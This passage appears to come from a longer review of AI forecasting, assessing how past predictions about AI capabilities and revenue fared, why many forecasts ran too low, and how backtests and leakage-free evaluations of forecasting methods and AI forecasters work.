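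One in five sounds much worse than Todd's "slightly too optimistic", partly because the ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and counts an event that happens a few months late as a miss. Todd found that things company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that pattern, at least inside his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code. Musk's forecast doesn't fit, and neither does Hinton's, since radiologists are still working.

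Whether Altman's prediction came true is a matter of interpretation. AI 2027 also predicted that agents would begin to work like employees in 2025, and its writers judged themselves fairly accurate. Company leaders could avoid this dispute by defining the event and giving a probability. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that the industry was 6 to 12 months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, and people will probably disagree about what "most" meant.

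### Benchmarks, revenue and the wider economy

Almost everyone underestimated AI revenue, whatever they believed about AGI. AI Digest's volunteers were among the most bullish people on AI, but they predicted only about half of the 2025 total. AI 2027 projected that its leading company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Part of the 2025 miss came from bad data. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure, using a number for OpenAI that was already months old, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. From the correct starting point, tripling gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the $30.4 billion outcome. Growth in 2025 was in fact 4.8-fold, and even that turned out to be too slow a guide to 2026:

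$30.4 billion × 4.8^(7/12) ≈ $76 billion by the end of July

OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion by then. Continuing the trend, a method that nobody in the 2022 tournament could reliably beat, would also have produced too low a forecast.

A similar thing happened to a forecast that had looked too high. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. A two-year scorecard found that revenue was well behind this, with the most generous estimate in March 2026 at $60 billion. Four months later, the two largest companies together had reached his figure. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may now be too high.

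Forecasts about the rest of the economy have been more accurate, mostly because they predicted little change. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. Anyone who assumed nothing would change would have made the same prediction, so the forecasters deserve little credit for it. Their accuracy also doesn't help much in judging who will be right about 2030, because people who expect AI to transform the economy and people who don't had largely agreed about 2026.

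Bullish forecasters were clearly too high on only one outcome, public concern about technology. AI Digest's volunteers expected three times as many Americans to name technology as the top problem as actually did. Some thought job losses would bring the subject to everyone's attention in 2025.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

The long list of missed questions suggests a lasting bias, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks because many of the misses may reflect the same surprise. The researchers answering the second survey and the participants in the tournament were both forecasting in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, so their errors should count as one surprise. Steinhardt's contest had gone wrong a year earlier, however, and the panel went wrong three years later. If these were three separate surprises, and forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too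 low each time, all three would be too low one time in eight. The volunteers' record for 2025 also counts against a bias that all forecasters share.

Reliance on base rates better explains the superforecasters' errors, because few things have ever changed as fast as AI. The same habit brought them closer to the truth on the climate questions, which supports this explanation. But the tournament's trend rule, which individuals couldn't beat, also relied entirely on the past. The superforecasters may have relied on the wrong part of the past. Forecasters would have expected little from AI if they looked at how often technologies live up to predictions, but a lot if they looked at recent AI scores.

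Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. One is that he read percentages linearly. On a steady trend, he says, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, while he had treated it as equal to going from 10% to 12%. A common way to put this right is to extrapolate the odds of success instead of the percentage. FrontierMath makes a good test. The best score at the end of 2024 was 2%, or 24% if one counts a result that OpenAI announced that December, and a year later it was 40%. Continuing each trend for nine months gives these forecasts for September 2026, when the real score was 94%:

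| Starting point in December 2024 | Straight line | Constant growth in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 69% | 90% |
| 24% | 52% | 54% |

Reading the scale correctly brings the forecast close to the actual result from the lower starting point, but makes almost no difference from the higher one. Todd's explanation is therefore correct but incomplete. A forecaster who read the scale correctly but chose the wrong year of data would still have been far off, and in December 2025 there was no obvious way to know which starting point would give the better forecast.

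His other reason is that progress sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra seems to have done something similar for 2026. METR's longest 50% time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. That is 2.3 doublings in about a year, or one roughly every five months, which lies between the old doubling time of seven months and the new one of four. This approach was sensible with so little data on the new trend. It explains the misses of 2025 and 2026 well, but not those of 2021 and 2022, which came before the speedup.

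The forecasts above were too low on average, but many people were also too sure of their forecasts. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, so he could tell that readers were overconfident before any question had resolved. He found the same overconfidence among people who expected AGI soon and people who thought language models were a fad.

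### Forecasters who grade themselves

In several of these records, the forecasters graded their own predictions. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the year ahead and grades the previous year's. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partly right forecasts get no credit and 57% if they get half credit. The forecasts were made without probabilities, so it is impossible to say whether 48% is good.

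Self-grading is least reliable when a prediction is vague. In a self-assessment, the AI 2027 team judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace. AI 2027 had predicted that companies would keep updating their models, so that "finishes training" would become a misnomer. The team counted this as correct because companies now release new versions more often. A reader who had taken the passage to mean daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B-minus, and pointed out that the scenario never specified how frequent the updates would be. Some of the gradable predictions were also easy because AI 2027 was published in April 2025, only a few months before the mid-2025 developments it forecast.

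The forecasters did most of what one could ask of people grading their own predictions. They published the predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, explained which averages would have looked better, and marked themselves so low on research speed-up that they later wondered whether they had been unfair. An outside judge would still be better, because forecasters who grade themselves have a reputation at stake when they decide which predictions to drop, which baseline to use and what counts as close enough. Even an honest person can't be sure which way that biased them.

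## Testing forecasting methods on the past

Long-range forecasts take years to check, so researchers also test forecasting methods on the past. In a backtest, the tester gives a method only the data that existed before some earlier date, then compares its forecast with what happened next. This can give a new method a track record in an afternoon, but the tester already knows what happened, which can easily bias the results.

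### How a backtest works

1. Pick a past date and remove all data that appeared after it.
2. Fix the method completely, including the rule for choosing which data it uses.
3. Forecast a later date that has also passed.
4. Compare the forecast with the outcome, and with the forecast of a simple baseline.
5. Repeat from several starting dates, and report the errors separately for each horizon, which is the time between the end of the data and the forecast date.

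On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65. As an example, two rules can be used to forecast the best score in August 2025 from earlier data. Both extend a straight line through the best model at the end of the data. The first rule starts the line at GPT-4, and the second starts it at whichever model was best three months before the data end. With data up to June 2024, the best model on their list was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81. It had gained 0.21 on GPT-4 in 15 months, or 0.014 a month, so the first rule forecasts 1.81 + 14 × 0.014 = 2.01.

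| Data end | Months ahead | Line from GPT-4 | Line from three months earlier | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | 14 | 2.01 | 2.46 | 2.65 |
| December 2024 | 8 | 2.54 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| April 2025 | 4 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.65 |

The first rule is almost exactly right at four months and 0.64 too low at 14 months. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting scores to time horizons, an error in the score multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × error), so a score 0.64 too low gives a time horizon too short by a factor of about 11.

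Even this example does not follow the first step, because its scores were calculated in late 2025 using results on benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, that did not exist in June 2024. A strict test would recalculate every score using only results available in June 2024. The three forecasts are also tested against the same outcome, so they provide much less evidence than three separate tests would.

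### Choosing with hindsight

The second rule did better, missing by 0.11 on average compared with 0.25 for the first. But 0.11 is not a fair estimate of its future error if we chose the rule after seeing the answers. The problem gets worse as the tester tries more methods. If 20 worthless methods each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

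Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, has six or seven times developed a trading strategy that looked spectacular on past prices and collapsed when he tested it properly. In *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) argues that AGI forecasts have the same fault, because forecasters can try many ways of dividing up past progress and then publish an error range that doesn't account for how many they tried. Tom Davidson's takeoff model has roughly 70 parameters, which form about 2,400 pairs, but its published sensitivity analysis mostly varies the parameters one at a time.

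Saks proposes widening each published range to allow for the alternatives a forecaster might have tried. Before doing the calculation, he predicted that this would widen the range of Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known 2024 forecast at least 2.3-fold. The actual figure was 1.285, and he reports the failed prediction in full. His diagnosis is sound, but the size of the correction isn't very trustworthy because it depends on how many alternatives a forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely disclose.

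Hindsight also affects the choice of benchmark. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone looking at AI test scores in 2013 might have forecast speech recognition for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A tester today will tend to pick benchmarks on which AI later improved, because those have plenty of data. A method that always predicts fast progress will then look more accurate than it is.

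### What the published tests found

In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early test based on training compute instead of dates. Owen fitted curves relating language models' scores to their training compute, then used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on a set of hard tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, and 18 points for individual tasks. The error was smaller for the average because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. At 3.6x growth a year, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 22 months, but a forecaster working in real time would also have had to predict the compute.

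Govind Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 language models. They chose one that uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, a score based on people's votes between pairs of model answers, and then uses that rating to predict benchmark scores. With this method, they forecast that the best AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was good for a year ahead. It was also a better test of the method than their backtest, which covered ordinary language-model benchmarks and not agents.

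Nobody seems to have published a formal backtest of METR's time-horizon trend, but its first year is easy to check. In early 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. The table shows projections from that estimate, starting in February 2025, using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its more recent one of four months. It compares them with METR's later estimates, two of which come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

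| Later model | Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

Projections based on the seven-month rate were too low by a factor of 2 after six months and 4.4 after a year, while those based on the four-month rate were never off by more than a factor of 1.8. METR revised its set of tasks during the year, so the estimates aren't perfectly comparable. METR used the slower rate for its main projection, which was the natural choice at the time because that rate was based on five more years of data.

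Ho and colleagues tested their own capability scale by ending the data at the start of September 2024 and extending a straight line for a year. The line was slightly too low. They chose the date with hindsight, knowing that reasoning models appeared soon after it, which made the test about as hard as possible. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model. We can't estimate the method's typical error from one deliberately difficult date.

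These tests of dated forecasts cover horizons of at most about one year. A forecast for 2036 made by the same methods has a horizon about ten times longer than any that has been tested.

The record is also too short to show which curve to extend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results about equally well. A steady exponential reaches a one-month horizon around September 2028, an accelerating curve reaches it around November 2027, and a curve that levels off almost never reaches it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) favours an S-curve, which levels off, and projected that the gains from reasoning would soon pass their fastest point. It judged its curves by how closely they matched the data used to fit them, the measure a backtest is meant to replace. No plateau had appeared by November, when METR found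 Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. However, the paper allows that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could restart growth, so continued progress would not necessarily rule out its S-curve.

### AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasters are hard to test on past events because they already know what happened. A superforecaster today can't forecast 2020 deaths from infectious disease as they would have in 2019. An AI model whose training text ended in 2019 has no information about COVID-19, so in principle researchers could give it questions from that year and score a seven-year forecast immediately.

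This would be worth doing because AI systems have become good forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, a test of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people extending trend lines had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Most of these systems are ordinary leading models run inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Alexander used one to estimate the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason.

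Such systems are hard to test on old questions because later information can leak in. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

Testing a forecaster only on questions that have already resolved can reveal some of the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects such questions, and one asks whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2040. Nobody could know that the answer was no until 2040, so a system that knows the test is taking place in 2026 can deduce that the answer is yes without knowing any mathematics. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. If a forecaster has a Brier score of 0 on the 10% of questions it can answer this way and 0.20 on the rest, its average falls to 0.18, which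 could be enough to overtake a human crowd.

Questions written afterwards from news reports can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of its questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to dates before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date. Others did date from before 2020, but the search engine ranked them highly because its rankings reflected what people cared about later.

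The last route is training data. GPT-4o's official knowledge cut-off was October 2023, and it normally responded that it had no information about later events. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. This isn't conclusive, because newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in October and the answer may have been a guess.

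Testers can reduce most of these problems by keeping only questions for which every possible answer would be known by the test date, searching a fixed archive of old pages, and using events from after the model's release. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends similar precautions, including a gap between the training period and the test. Paleka and colleagues also want tests to cover several separate periods, because one lucky assumption can decide many answers. For example, in a test on AI progress from 2022 to 2026, a system that assumed everything would go faster than expected would have done very well.

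A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. Finance researchers have built a yearly series of such models called ChronoGPT, and the History LLMs project has trained models on text that ends as early as 1913. If the documents are dated correctly, the training data can't include later events. But these models are small, and much less text survives from earlier periods, so a poor forecast might only show that the model was weak.

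The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test AI forecasts in a game instead of on real history. It uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's forecast with the range of outcomes and see what difference the decision made, which they can't do with history because it has only one outcome. Skill at forecasting Freeciv games may not carry over to the real world, where the rules can change, but researchers can use the game to test conditional forecasts. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions.

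Good results on elections and wars are weak evidence that an AI system can forecast AI. The top AI systems and the top human forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, only months before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers at the institute say that telling such a system to adopt the views of people who expect AGI soon doesn't help much, because it raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what those views imply.

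### Checking a timeline model from outside

A timeline model contains much more than a fitted trend, so a backtest can check only part of it. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues propose a wider programme of outside checks, parts of which have begun. They want independent teams to rebuild the main models, vary the inputs, write rival models with different structures, and look for scenarios in which the forecasts fail. They also want regular forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, and better data from inside AI companies.

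| Check | What exists | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication | titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model; Crox's comparison of Davidson's inputs with later data | Funded teams that do this routinely |
| Sensitivity analysis | Results for different settings, published by some modellers | Tests that vary many inputs together |
| Rival models | Several curve shapes fitted to METR's data | Full timeline models that don't start from compute or time horizons |
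| Predictions registered in advance | AI 2027's dated predictions | Rules, also fixed in advance, for scoring and revising them |
| Intermediate milestones | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel; Metaculus tournaments | Evidence that accuracy on them carries over to AGI |
| Internal data | METR's investigation at Anthropic; some figures from OpenAI and Google | Regular reports in a common format |

Replication seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, since titotal's critique needed no special access or new data. Sarma and colleagues want the institutions that do such work to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

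Sensitivity analysis can show which disputes matter. When METR (2026) tested its own assumptions, one approach suggested that correcting for noise in the human completion times would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. With a doubling time of four months, a 30% reduction delays a forecast date by only about two months if growth continues at the same rate. But the correction would mostly affect the newest models, so it would also lower the estimated growth rate, which could delay the date much more.

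Registering a prediction is most useful when the forecaster also says in advance what would change it. Saks points out that Cotra moved her median by about twelve years between 2020 and 2022 without a rule she had committed to beforehand. The change was probably an improvement, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the method and how much from her judgement. A modeller who expects AI to speed up research could, for example, publish the speed-up expected in each of the next four quarters and say how large an error would make them change the equations.

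Company data is the hardest to get. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record, in a standard format, the share of code and experiments that AI agents produce and the agents' error rates. The figures could stay private at first and go to regulators or trusted evaluators later. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company may agree to a deep investigation and then withhold much of the evidence, so voluntary reports may not be enough. Sarma and colleagues also admit that if the shortest timelines are right, most of their agenda would come too late.

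### The advantage climate models have

Climate scientists face a similar problem, since nobody can wait until 2100 to check a projection. But they can run their models on past climates very different from today's. At the peak of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, the Earth had huge ice sheets and much less carbon dioxide in the air, and ocean sediments and other natural records indicate how cold it was.

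In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran a leading American climate model, CESM2, under the conditions at the height of the last ice age. It simulated a world more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation, far colder than natural records indicate. They concluded that the model was probably too sensitive to greenhouse gases, a fault that is hard to detect from the past century of warming alone.

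Climate models can be tested on the ice age of 21,000 years ago because the physics of the atmosphere was the same then. AI forecasters have no equivalent test, because there has been no period in which machines did most of the research. They could try their growth equations on computer chess or chip design, where decades of data exist, but nobody knows whether AI research follows the same rules as chip design. Climate modelling also draws on decades of work by large competing teams, while most influential AI timeline models come from one person or a small group.

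### What a backtest can't settle

AI tests quickly become too easy to distinguish between new models. GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU exam questions when researchers introduced them in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models score in the high 80s, so MMLU is of little use for comparing them. METR's tasks are becoming too easy as well. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Lee reports a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. If the outcome is this uncertain, a backtest can't distinguish a good forecast from one that is off by a year.

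Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks run out only if 50% success is enough. Claude Mythos solved nearly all of them at that standard, but there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right that a stricter standard would keep the existing tasks useful for longer, but an 80% horizon is also more sensitive to mislabelled tasks and to errors in the human completion times.

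Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips became a target for the whole industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the best time horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping METR's curve rising. If so, the trend continues partly because people believe in it, and it could end abruptly if investors lost confidence. Forecasts of harm can work the other way, since a convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and a backtest would then count the warning as a mistake.

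The hardest problem is a change in trend with no precedent in the data. Epoch AI estimates that leading models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been about 14 points too low after two years, however well that trend had predicted results in earlier tests.

Forecasters could watch for such breaks instead of trying to predict them. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data, and their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. An alarm is therefore at most about 2.6 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.38) with a doubling as without one. On the real data, the method estimated that the pace rose 1.95-fold in 2024, just short of the twofold rise needed to trigger an alarm.

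Timeline models differ most on how much AI will speed up its own development, and backtests help least with that question. Because people did nearly all AI research until recently, a model with a strong feedback loop and a model with none make almost the same predictions for the years before 2024. A good score on those years is hardly any evidence for either. Their predictions diverge only once AI does a substantial share of the work. METR's report on Anthropic covers the first such period that outsiders have examined closely, which lasted about a year.
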